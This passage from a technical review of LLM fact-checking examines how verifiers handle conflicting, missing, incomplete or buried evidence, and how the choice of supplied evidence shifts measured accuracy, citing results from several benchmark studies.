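The models also gave True or False verdicts on claims correctly labelled as having insufficient evidence. The panel did so on 6 of 35 such claims (17%), close to its rate of 18.7% on Conflicting claims. The four models tested individually made this error less often than they chose a side on Conflicting claims, but with only 35 claims, some of the differences could be due to chance.

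Xu repeated the test on claims from VitaminC, joining a supporting passage and a refuting passage to create each conflict. The four models answered True or False on 24% to 38% of these claims. Three of them did so more often on claims that lacked evidence, and the fourth did so equally often. Xu concludes that the models underuse both the verdict for mixed evidence and the verdict for missing evidence.

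Of the four models, gpt-oss-120b chose a side most often on AVeriTeC but least often on the VitaminC claims. VitaminC's passages come from successive versions of Wikipedia pages, so some of the conflicts between them may just be updates. If a claim is about the present, a verifier that follows the newer passage is right to choose a side.

According to Xu, more searching can help when evidence is missing but not when the model already has evidence for both sides. This is true if the verdict concerns only a fixed set of passages. But in practice, another search could resolve some conflicts by finding a retraction, a publication date or information about an unreliable source.

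### Recognising a conflict without reporting it

Xu next tested whether the models had failed to notice the conflicts. In a new conversation, Xu gave each model the claim and the evidence again, without its earlier verdict or any list of labels. The model had to judge whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and quote a passage for each.

GPT-5.6 Terra identified a conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side (66%), and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45 (62%). They reported a conflict in only 8% and 12%, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had judged correctly, so they were not simply agreeing that every set of evidence was mixed.

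The other two models failed a check that Xu had set in advance. To pass, a model had to recognise a conflict in at least 70% of the cases where it had answered Conflicting. Mistral Small 4 did so in 54% of its cases and gpt-oss-120b in 56%, so Xu draws no conclusion about either model.

The follow-up question directs attention to the two sides of the evidence, so the results show that two models could recognise most of these conflicts when asked, but not that they had noticed them when they gave their verdicts. To address this, Xu ran a second test in which each model listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with its list in view. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side on 27 Conflicting claims, and for 18 of them it had listed evidence against its own verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side on 33 and had listed evidence against its verdict for 23 of them.

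Models therefore did not reach most of these verdicts by overlooking the opposing evidence. But a model that sees evidence on both sides and chooses one may still be right, because one side may be much stronger. Whether the verdict is an error depends on whether the label Conflicting is right.

Xu also examined the probabilities that gpt-oss-120b assigned to possible verdicts. In all 57 cases in that run where the model chose a side on a Conflicting claim, "Conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely words. But the model had in effect already decided while writing a short explanation before its verdict, so a low probability for "Conflicting" at that point does not show that the model never considered it.

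### Partial remedies and their costs

Majority voting hid some of the panel's uncertainty. Xu examined 27 cases in which the panel had answered True or False on a Conflicting claim and all three votes were available. In 13 of them, one model had answered neither True nor False and the other two had outvoted it. The panel could instead return Conflicting whenever any member chooses it.

Xu also tried withholding True or False verdicts when the panel's average confidence was below 0.90. In another method, Claude Haiku 4.5 divided each claim into parts and checked the evidence for each one. If the evidence for any part was mixed, the system changed a True or False verdict to Conflicting. The table shows how often each method gave True or False on the Conflicting claims and how often it was right on the 100 supported or refuted claims.

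| Method | True or False on Conflicting claims | Correct on supported or refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels, majority vote | 88.7% | 95% |
| Four labels, majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| Conflicting if any member chooses it | 10.0% | 67% |
| Confidence threshold of 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
| Check of each part | 10.0% | 65% |
| Check of each part and confidence threshold | 6.0% | 56% |

Every step that reduced unwarranted verdicts also reduced correct ones. The panel's confidence was a poor guide to whether its verdict was right, averaging 0.90 when it wrongly chose a side and 0.93 when it chose the right one. Checking each part of a claim could lead to rejecting a well-supported claim over a minor detail, such as the claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for her tough exercise routine.

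Listing the evidence before giving a verdict helped three of the four models tested individually. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate on Conflicting claims fell from 29% to 18%, but its false Conflicting verdicts on one-sided claims rose from 9% to 20%. In this sample, it made 17 fewer errors on Conflicting claims and 11 more false Conflicting verdicts. gpt-oss-120b showed the clearest improvement, as its error rate on Conflicting claims fell from 48% to 39% with no rise in false Conflicting verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5's error rate fell from 30% to 22%, while Mistral Small 4 showed no clear change.

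### How reliable are the Conflicting labels?

All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which Xu could not independently confirm. The benchmark's annotators had an overall kappa of 0.619, where 1 is perfect agreement. There is no separate figure for the Conflicting label, which is one of the rarer ones and may be less reliable than the others.

Xu planned an independent review but completed only a trial round, in which two people labelled 20 claims using the same written rules. One found three claims whose conflict should stand, and the other found two different ones. After discussing the five, they kept one. In a separate reading of the same 20 claims, 9 had no definite truth conditions, usually because they gave no time period or used an undefined word such as "unfair". Xu therefore presents every rate as a measure of disagreement with the dataset's labels, not as a confirmed rate of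 error.

Some examples show why people might disagree about the Conflicting label. One claim with that label is "face masks cause hypoxia". The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a warning about long use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. The panel answered False with an average confidence of 0.96, and many readers would agree that the general claim is false. A worked example in Xu's prompt uses the claim that a country had 75,000 flu deaths one year and almost none the next. According to the evidence, the first figure was 21,909 and the second was correct. The prompt gives Conflicting as the answer, although a claim that is wrong about one of its two figures is false.

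AVeriTeC's label also covers accurate claims that leave out context, and the evidence for such a claim need not refute it. This may explain some cases where the models chose a side and later found no conflict.

Results for open-weights models can also depend on which service hosts them. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and claims, and the verdicts matched on 78% of the claims. The model chose a side on 48% of Conflicting claims through one service and 39% through the other. That gap is larger than some of the differences between models, but Xu didn't repeat runs on the same service to measure how much results vary from run to run.

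### Finding both sides

Xu's models received evidence that annotators had already collected, but a real search may find evidence for only one side. Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, therefore searched for each claim and for a negated version of it. On AVeriTeC claims with evidence from Google, adding the second search raised the accuracy of all five models tested, including Llama 3.1 405B and Phi-4, by 1 to 4 percentage points.

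Replacing the terms of a claim with their opposites does not always negate it. The model that wrote the negations turned "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" into "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine". Both statements could be true, so evidence for the second would not refute the first.

Adding sources did not always improve accuracy. Biswas and Uzuner combined evidence from Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google. On political claims from the LIAR dataset, every model was 9 to 12 points less accurate with the combined evidence than with Google alone.

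### Choosing by source credibility

Ge and colleagues tested whether information about sources helps a verifier decide between them. They started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question and collected up to ten web pages from Google. GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting pages for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them. These two sets make up the CONFACT dataset.

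The researchers gave three open-weights models (Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Mistral) expert source ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They tried removing pages from unreliable sources, ranking reliable sources higher, and describing each source next to its passage. In some runs, they also used a language model to describe sources that had no expert rating.

Describing the sources worked best, but the gains were modest. On the 287 claims that people had checked, Mistral's macro-F1 rose from 68.0% to 72.4% when it reasoned step by step with the expert ratings. On the same claims, all three models had a lower macro-F1 when the expert ratings were used to rank passages than when the models were asked for a direct answer without ratings. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most credible source may not have the most relevant passage. Removing unreliable sources can also remove context that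 a verifier needs to recognise a misleading claim.

Accuracy is misleading here because the answer is No for 82% of these claims. Mistral, Llama and Qwen all reached 82.9% accuracy when they judged each passage separately and took a majority vote, which is about what always answering No would score. Their macro-F1 was only 49%.

People also find it hard to judge sources. CONFACT's annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, and often trusted sources that experts had flagged as unreliable. In a small test with 20 claims, four researchers were right 49% of the time without source information and 50% with the expert ratings, and they often answered that they were unsure.

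### Adding up the evidence on each side

The CoVer system of Zhang and colleagues gives more weight to better passages. A language model labels each passage's stance and scores it from 0 to 1 on four qualities: how directly it addresses the claim, whether it concerns the same person, time, place and numbers, how reliable its source is, and how much factual information it contains. The passage's weight *q* is the average of the four scores. CoVer then compares two sums:

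*A*(support) = the sum of *q* over supporting passages

*A*(refute) = the sum of *q* over refuting passages.

Suppose three websites repeat the rumour about Pogba and each gets a weight of 0.3, while the BBC's report gets 0.95. A simple vote would favour the rumour by three to one, but CoVer, which adds the weights, would favour the BBC by 0.95 to 0.9. A fourth copy of the rumour would raise the supporting total to 1.2 and reverse the result. CoVer would then check whether the strongest supporting passages establish the claim, and whether they confirm it directly or only repeat it. If either check fails, or if the two totals are equal, CoVer answers False.

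CoVer, run on GPT-4o, reached 88.4% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 77.1% on the 287 CONFACT claims. The best of the other methods in the comparison, also run on GPT-4o, had a macro-F1 of 67.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also built a dataset called ContraNote from Community Notes, the system through which users of X add corrections and context to posts. Its conflict task has 33,686 posts that some contributors judged misleading and others judged not misleading. The correct label, Supported or Refuted, depends on how helpful users rated the notes.

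| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Refuted | 81.5% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| CoVer | 86.0% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| Source descriptions, from Ge and colleagues | 82.8% | 73.4% | 76.1% |

CoVer had the highest accuracy, but its lead over the method that uses source descriptions was not statistically significant, and it did worse on the other two measures. Judging from its scores, it recognised only about 30% of the Supported posts, compared with 66% for the other method. Its tendency to answer False helps accuracy on a dataset where most posts are Refuted, but makes it miss many accurate posts.

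The labels reflect a consensus among users, which is not always a factual finding. In a sample the researchers read, 33% of the disagreements were about whether a post needed a note at all, for example because it was satire. CoVer's main version also has no Conflicting verdict, so it has to resolve every disagreement, even if the evidence leaves it open.

### Do answers disclose the disagreement?

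A written answer can report a conflict without using a special label. ConflictScore, the measure developed by Liu and colleagues, tests whether it does. A language model divides an answer into separate claims and labels every document's stance on each one. The first score is the share of claims that have at least one document on each side. The second is the average, over all claims, of

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents).

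Lower scores are better. Suppose two documents recommend vaccination for the general public and two describe medical exceptions. Two documents support the answer "everyone should get vaccinated" and two conflict with it, so it scores 1 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second. An answer that recommends vaccination but mentions the exceptions can score 0 on both, because each document supports at least part of it.

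Liu and colleagues tested the labelling step on 2,293 examples from existing datasets, including ConflictingQA. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified 90% of the conflicts and 98% of the cases without one. Identifying a conflict is much easier than deciding whether it should stand, because the model only has to find one document on each side.

The researchers then had three models write reports on 100 controversial topics from ConflictingQA, using documents that disagreed. Some prompts told the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and others added detailed rules for doing so. The table shows the share of claims in the reports that some documents supported and others contradicted.

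| Model | No instruction about conflict | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The instructions barely changed the scores, but this does not prove that the reports ignored the disagreements. If a report says that one study found a benefit and another found none, a reader would consider this balanced, but ConflictScore may split that statement into two claims and count each as disputed. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be why the detailed rules did not help more.

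ConflictScore can also give a model feedback on its answers. Liu and colleagues had four models use ten documents from Google to answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The models then received a report of any conflicts and answered again. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 84.2% to 85.2% for GPT-4.1 mini. Telling Gemini to be more careful with the evidence, without giving it the conflict report, raised its score to 86.8%, so part of its gain came from the added care.

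The feedback does not indicate which documents a model should trust. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. After the feedback, it changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative documents said that chewing it was also banned.

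## Irrelevant or incomplete evidence and the Unknown verdict

Under an evidence-based answer key, Unknown is the right verdict whenever the supplied text does not settle the claim. The text may be irrelevant to the claim, or it may lack just one fact needed to settle it.

### Two opposite errors

A verifier makes an *unwarranted decision* when it answers True or False but the evidence doesn't justify either, and an *unwarranted abstention* when it answers Unknown but the evidence settles the claim. The invented verifier in the first section answered True or False on eight of the ten claims whose correct verdict was Unknown (80%), and Unknown on three of the other 90 (3%). Either rate alone can mislead, because a verifier can avoid all unwarranted decisions by always answering Unknown, or all unwarranted abstentions by never answering Unknown.

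The harm from each error depends on how the verdicts are used. An unwarranted decision misinforms readers if a website publishes verdicts automatically, and an unwarranted abstention wastes the time of people who check every Unknown by hand.

Recent models sometimes answer True or False without enough evidence, and sometimes answer Unknown when they have enough. In Xu's tests, four models answered True or False on 9% to 29% of claims that lacked evidence. In one test in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Qwen3.5 9B judged 293 claims using passages from small collections of reference evidence. The correct verdict was True or False for 215 of them, but the system returned Unknown for 34 of those (16%). In 33 of the 34 cases, the model had received all the evidence the annotators used.

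The model's own verdict was Unknown in only 15 of these 33 cases. In the other 18, its verdict was True or False, but a program that checked its reply changed the verdict to Unknown. For example, one claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model's reasoning was correct that the passage refuted this, but the verdict it entered was "supported". The program found no supporting passage and returned Unknown. On the AVeriTeC claims, the program's rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%.

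Some of the model's own abstentions may have been justified, because the annotators may have accepted weaker proof than its instructions required.

### From unrelated text to near misses

Insufficient evidence can be easy or hard to recognise. For the claim "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 and carried trams", the correct verdict for each of these invented passages is Unknown.

| Kind of evidence | Passage | What is missing |
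|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | A report on a football match | Everything |
| Same subject, no bearing | The bridge is 200 metres long and painted green | The year and the trams |
| Missing link | Trams crossed the bridge from its first day, and it opened in the same year as Harrow station | The year the station opened |
| Part of the claim | The bridge opened in 1932 | The trams |

A verifier can reject the football report because it never mentions the bridge. To reject the last two passages, it has to determine what they establish and compare that with each part of the claim. These near misses therefore test whether a verifier can detect insufficient evidence rather than just a change of subject, which is mostly what random text tests.

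Near misses also share many words with the claim, and a verifier may have learned to treat shared words as a sign of support. In FEVER, 69% of words overlap for supported claims, 59% for refuted claims and 54% for claims without enough evidence, according to *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022).

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested how the choice of Unknown examples in training affects a verifier. They trained several versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, on SciFact claims, keeping the supported and refuted examples comparable and changing only the text paired with the Unknown examples. The test used 54 near misses that two people had confirmed as insufficient evidence.

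| Text in the Unknown training examples | Correctly answered Unknown | Wrongly answered True | Wrongly answered False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that share many words with the claim | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Sentences from a cited abstract that are not evidence | 68% | 7% | 25% |
| Random unrelated passages | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Sentences from predictable positions in a document | 0% | 91% | 9% |

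A version trained with a fixed "no evidence" marker also scored 0%, although it scored 100% when the test contained the same marker. It had learned to recognise the marker. The FEVER verifier that Thorne and colleagues trained on random sentences had a milder form of this problem. Training on a mixture of all five kinds of text raised DeBERTa's score on the near misses to 92%.

Qwen2.5 7B, a general-purpose model from 2024, recognised 52 of the 54 near misses without any of this training, partly because it overused the label. It answered Unknown on 45% of claims in a test where the right share was 34%. After training with the "no evidence" marker, it recognised only 1% of the near misses. Fine-tuning a capable model on a benchmark with artificial Unknown examples could therefore make it much worse at judging real search results.

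People need to check near misses before using them as a test. Qiu and colleagues examined 250 candidates and found that 11% supported or refuted the claim, or were ambiguous or invalid. It is also unclear which kind of near miss is hardest, because the 54 test examples were too few to compare the kinds and the two annotators often disagreed about which kind an example was.

### Deleting details from good evidence

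Another way to create near misses is to remove information from evidence that settles a claim. Atanasova and colleagues did this in 2022 using three older classifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, trained on FEVER, HOVER and VitaminC. They started with claims that all three had judged correctly, then deleted whole sentences or optional phrases, such as dates, numbers and adverbs, from the evidence. Annotators judged whether the remaining text was enough to settle the claim.

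The researchers collected 1,000 cases in which all three classifiers treated the shortened evidence as sufficient, and annotators found it insufficient in 430 of them. In another 1,000 cases, all three classifiers judged the evidence insufficient, and the annotators agreed in 972. The classifiers were therefore much more reliable when they agreed that evidence was insufficient than when they agreed that it was sufficient. These figures are not error rates for ordinary claims, because the researchers selected equal numbers of cases based on how the classifiers had answered.

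The classifiers detected 63% of missing dates that mattered but only 21% of missing adverbs. For example, one claim was that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. With "heavily" removed, the evidence still shows that he revised the screenplay, but not how much.

The classifiers also tended to make different errors. ALBERT was best at noticing insufficient evidence and worst at recognising sufficient evidence, while BERT was the reverse. Atanasova and colleagues improved macro-F1 on the shortened evidence by up to 17.8 points by training on examples with missing information. This training also raised scores on the ordinary tests by up to 2.6 points, so it did not simply replace one error with the other.

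### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same distinction to question answering, calling a text sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definite, plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in France and another in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

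The definition doesn't require the text to be true, so one can judge whether the text is sufficient without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly for 93% of 115 human-labelled questions.

The larger models in the study, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did well when the text was sufficient but often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when it was not. Two smaller models, Mistral 3 and Gemma 2, often abstained or answered wrongly even with sufficient text. Later results do not show the same differences between large and small models. Qwen3.5 9B abstained despite complete evidence, like the smaller models in the study, but in the comparison by Pavlíček and colleagues, the 27B version abstained more often than the 9B version.

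The best models in the study also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Memory explains some of these answers, but models still answered some questions correctly after Joren and colleagues removed those that a model could answer without any text. A partial clue in the text may have been enough to complete what the model already knew. In claim verification, an answer key based on the evidence would count such answers as unwarranted decisions.

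The researchers then used sufficiency and a model's confidence to decide when the model should answer. When Gemini, GPT and Gemma models did answer, this method raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. Training a model to abstain was less successful. Mistral 3 could learn to abstain more often, but it then gave fewer correct answers.

### When the evidence is silent

A search may return text about the right subject that doesn't mention the fact in the claim. Researchers disagree about whether this omission can count as evidence against the claim.

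In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) checked encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. They told their verifier, GPT-4.1 nano, never to judge a claim refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. For example, if the claim is that a school was founded in 1920 and the evidence gives only its location and the subjects it teaches, the verdict is "insufficient". The verdict is "refuted" only if the evidence contradicts the claim, such as by giving a founding date of 1850.

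In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for ProClaim, a system that checks claims against the scientific literature. ProClaim labels a claim "Refute" if the evidence contradicts it or if a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. They argue that readers should not accept a scientific claim until evidence establishes it.

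How much silence proves depends on how likely the search was to find support if the claim were true. Let *p* be the probability of the claim before the search, and *d* the probability that the search would find support for it if it were true. Assume that the search never finds support for a false claim. After an empty search, the probability that the claim is true is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

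Suppose the claim is "A fire closed the Harrow Bridge for a month in 1950" and *p* is 0.5. The table compares two searches that find no mention of a fire.

| Text searched | *d* | Probability after the search | LLMpedia rule | ProClaim rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short page about the bridge | 0.20 | 44% | Insufficient | No label clearly fits |
| The local newspaper's complete archive for 1950 | 0.95 | 5% | Insufficient | Refute |

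The correct label for the newspaper archive depends on the rule, because the lack of any mention there is strong evidence against the claim, but no sentence contradicts it. The same lack on the short page is little evidence either way. ProClaim's definitions don't cover the short page, since "Refute" requires a thorough search and "Uncertain" is for relevant evidence that fails to resolve the claim. Unknown would be the sensible verdict there.

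LLMpedia's rule that silence does not count as refutation is defensible when the evidence is narrow. Saeed and Razniewski retrieved either the Wikipedia article on a subject or up to three other web pages. They searched only for the subject's name, not for the particular fact, so the fact's absence was weak evidence that the claim was false. The rule also had a large effect on the results. For GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects covered by Wikipedia, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. If silence had counted as refutation, the share of refuted claims could have risen to about 32%.

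Even with the rule in the prompt, the verifier sometimes labeled a claim "refuted" when the evidence just didn't address it. A program changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient" because their explanations contained phrases such as "does not mention". A person who reviewed verdicts based on Wikipedia agreed with 82% of the "refuted" ones, 88% of the "supported" ones and 94% of the "insufficient" ones. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the lower agreement on "refuted" verdicts to the difficulty of distinguishing evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that doesn't address it.

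ProClaim's rule is defensible when true claims of the same kind usually leave a record and the search covers the places where that record would be. It also suits a database whose curators accept an entry only if publications support it. But Ai and colleagues use "Refute" to mean that the evidence does not justify accepting the claim, which is weaker than saying that the claim is false. If an interface displays "False" instead, readers will think the evidence shows that the claim is false.

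The rule is risky when the search is shallow. One set of 85 claims in the study concerns isomeric states, which are long-lived excited states of atomic nuclei. The correct label is "Support" for 77 of them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the top five abstracts from one search, it gave a wrong verdict of "Support" or "Refute" on about 47 claims. Only eight claims should be refuted, so at least 39 of these errors were "Refute" verdicts on real states. ProClaim, which used the same model but searched repeatedly and kept a record of the facts it found, gave only about 10 wrong verdicts. It still abstained on 36% of the claims.

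A system that counts empty searches as evidence also needs to decide when it has searched enough. ProClaim uses a separate judge to score whether the collected evidence is sufficient, and the system can stop once the score reaches 0.8. On a sample of 200 claims, 77% of verdicts were correct when the judge was a small neural network trained for the task, and 76% when it was Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the system was instead instructed to use a fixed number of rounds, 65% were correct.

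### Confidence with irrelevant and incomplete evidence

If models became less confident when their evidence was insufficient, a system could use low confidence as a signal to answer Unknown. A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues tested whether they do by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to answer questions and state how confident they were. The incomplete evidence omitted about half the sentences of the original evidence, and the irrelevant evidence came from another question in the same dataset. These are the results for science questions.

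| Evidence | GPT-3.5 Turbo: confidence | GPT-3.5 Turbo: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 67% | 93% | 73% |
| Irrelevant | 71% | 53% | 86% | 70% |
| Incomplete | 93% | 77% | 95% | 82% |
| Complete | 94% | 84% | 99% | 92% |

Irrelevant evidence lowered confidence, as it had on the trivia questions, but it also lowered accuracy, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's lower confidence was at least appropriate.

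Incomplete evidence is a harder problem for a system that relies on confidence. It made both models more confident than they were with no evidence, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was almost as confident as it was with complete evidence. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 points when the evidence was incomplete and by 10 points when it was complete. A confidence threshold would therefore miss many cases of incomplete evidence. The results support this only indirectly, because the remaining sentences may sometimes have contained the answer and the task did not measure Unknown verdicts.

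Kim and colleagues also tried irrelevant evidence from a different field, such as solutions to arithmetic problems alongside science questions. This moved the models' confidence and accuracy closer to their levels without evidence. Irrelevant text from the same field was more distracting, which fits the finding that models find nearly relevant text harder to reject than random text.

### Relevant evidence buried in irrelevant text

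A search often returns irrelevant text along with the evidence a verifier needs. In a February 2026 study, Bernardelle and colleagues tested whether the amount of irrelevant text and the position of the evidence matter. They placed the complete reference evidence for each claim inside a Wikipedia article about llamas. The combined text was about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes). The evidence appeared at one of eleven positions, from the beginning to the end.

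The next table shows accuracy on FEVEROUS. The ranges cover the four lengths.

| Model | Evidence alone | Evidence at the beginning | Evidence in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 56–70% | 46–53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82% | 69–75% | 52–63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 79–80% | 55–69% |
| Qwen3 32B | 82% | 80–84% | 76–83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 83–84% | 71–83% |

The three smaller models could do worse with evidence in the middle than with no evidence. They scored 61% or 62% on these claims without evidence, but their lowest scores with the evidence in the middle were 46% to 55%. The two larger models stayed above their scores without evidence.

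The effect of the extra text varied more across the other datasets. On HOVER, the models scored 61% to 65% with the evidence alone, and 52% to 61% when the evidence was four-fifths of the way through the text. The largest drops were on Climate-FEVER, where Qwen2.5 7B scored between 33% and 44% with the evidence at the same position, compared with 75% without any evidence. About 72% of the Climate-FEVER claims have the same label, so at 33% the model got more than half of the claims with that label wrong.

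Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence was at the beginning or end of the text. But Qwen3 32B's accuracy on FEVEROUS fell to 70% with the evidence at the end of a 4,000-token text, lower than its worst score with the evidence in the middle. Longer texts also tended to reduce accuracy, although both Qwen3 models did worst on average at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000.

The models could answer only that the evidence supported or refuted the claim, so a model that failed to find the evidence had to guess or rely on memory. The test cannot show whether it would have answered Unknown if that had been an option. An article about llamas is also easier to recognise as irrelevant than most search results, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that text on the claim's subject could distract a verifier more. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, replacing the small evidence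 collections with all of Wikipedia reduced accuracy mainly on claims whose correct verdict was Unknown.

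## How the evidence supplied changes measured accuracy

The same model can score very differently on the same claims when researchers change the evidence supplied with them. A single sentence that settles a claim is easy to use, ten web pages are harder to use, and an open web search may return a published fact-check that states the verdict. The table lists common choices of evidence and what a score measures and leaves out for each.

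| Evidence supplied | What the score measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Memory, and guesses from the claim's wording | Any use of evidence |
| The passage that settles the claim | Judgement of a short, relevant text | Finding that text |
| The full page with that passage | Judgement, and finding the passage on the page | Choosing between pages |
| Several pages, one with the passage | Judgement, and choosing between pages | Searches that miss the right page |
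| Search results from a fixed collection | Search and judgement together | Which of the two caused an error |
| Open web search | A result close to everyday use | Whether the model judged the claim or found a published verdict |
| Published fact-checks | Matching a claim to an earlier fact-check | Checking a new claim |

### One passage, one page or ten pages

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six models on JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark that separates several of these tasks. The claims come from language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Two models from a pool of eleven answered each question, and another model split the 170 answers into 1,913 claims. Three annotators checked every claim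 against up to ten pages from approved websites, such as those of government bodies and newspapers. They recorded the passage that settled the claim, or labelled it Unknown if they found none. The scores cover 1,738 claims, because the other 175, such as value judgements, cannot be checked.

The models judged each claim with no evidence, with the deciding passage, with up to 6,000 characters of the page around that passage, and with excerpts of up to 600 characters from each candidate page. The candidate excerpts included the deciding passage whenever the annotators had recorded one, so the last condition tests whether a model can choose the right source, but not whether a search can find it. The table gives macro-F1.

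| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | Full page | Candidate pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B | 44.4% | 69.1% | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | 46.3% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 62.2% |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 48.5% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 62.4% |
| Mistral Nemo Japanese | 49.0% | 72.4% | 62.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.9% | 77.0% | 70.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.0% | 75.3% | 71.8% | 70.5% |

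The gap between the best and worst models was 8 points when they were given the deciding passage and 25 points when they were given the candidate pages. LLM-jp-4 matched Claude Sonnet 5 with the deciding passage but was 8 points behind it with the candidate pages. A benchmark that supplied only the passage would make these two models look equally good.

When the models were given several pages instead of one, accuracy fell by 5 to 11 points for the four smaller models and by about one point or less for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. The smaller models seem to have had trouble deciding which source to use. The length of the text probably doesn't explain the drop, because ten excerpts of 600 characters are no longer than the 6,000 characters from a single page.

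The claims labelled Unknown, about a third of those scored, complicate the comparison. The annotators recorded no passage for these claims, and Niwa and colleagues do not specify what text came with them in the passage and full-page conditions. If the evidence section was empty, a model could have inferred the label from its absence, and part of the drop in accuracy on candidate pages would come from losing that cue.

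The labels follow an evidence-based key, so the scores without evidence may understate what the models remember.

### The surrounding answer, the date and the importance of a claim

A system that checks a chatbot's answer could show the verifier the whole answer as well as the claim. Niwa and colleagues tested this by adding the original question and answer to the prompt. When the prompt also contained the deciding passage, macro-F1 fell to between 33% and 37% for the four smaller models, about half of what it was without the question and answer. GPT-5.1 dropped from 77.6% to 71.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5 dropped only from 76.1% to 75.0%.

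When the prompt included the answer from which a claim had been extracted, the smaller models answered True to almost everything. LLM-jp-4's share of True verdicts rose from 54% to 93%, although only 53% of the claims were true. The prompt told the models to judge the claim alone and warned that the answer might be wrong, but Niwa and colleagues suggest that the models treated the answer as evidence. The answer nearly always agreed with the claim because the claim came from it.

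The researchers also tried stating the date on which they had collected the evidence, which could matter because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. Adding the date raised Llama 3.1 Swallow's macro-F1 from 45.8% to 52.1% when the model was given candidate pages, but lowered Qwen3 Swallow's from 69.5% to 66.6% when it was given the deciding passage. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and LLM-jp-4 showed no significant change under any condition. The study does not report how many answers had changed since the models were trained, so a small effect does not prove that a model did not use the date.

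The annotators also marked whether each claim answered the question directly or only added related information. For the ambulance question, a claim that the call is free is a direct answer, while a claim about hospital fees is additional. With the full page, every model was 4 to 12 points less accurate on the direct answers, though the difference was significant for only three models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy (74.6%) but was less accurate than GPT-5.1 on the direct answers (67.0% compared with 70.7%). The additional claims outnumber the direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, so overall accuracy mostly reflects claims that matter less to the person who asked.

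### Small collections and full collections

JSFactCheckBench guarantees that a recorded deciding passage is among the candidate pages, but a real search can miss it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues followed the reference evidence through a system built on Qwen3.5 9B to find where each error began. For every claim, they recorded:

1. whether the collection contained the reference evidence;
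2. whether the search returned it among up to 40 candidates;
3. whether it was among the passages, at most eight, that the model received;
4. what verdict the model gave;
5. whether a checking program changed that verdict.

The experiment tested the same 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC against small and full collections of evidence. The small collections held only text that the benchmarks' annotators had used, with 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0 and between one and ten question–answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. The full collections held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for the first two benchmarks and 72,768 archived web documents for AVeriTeC.

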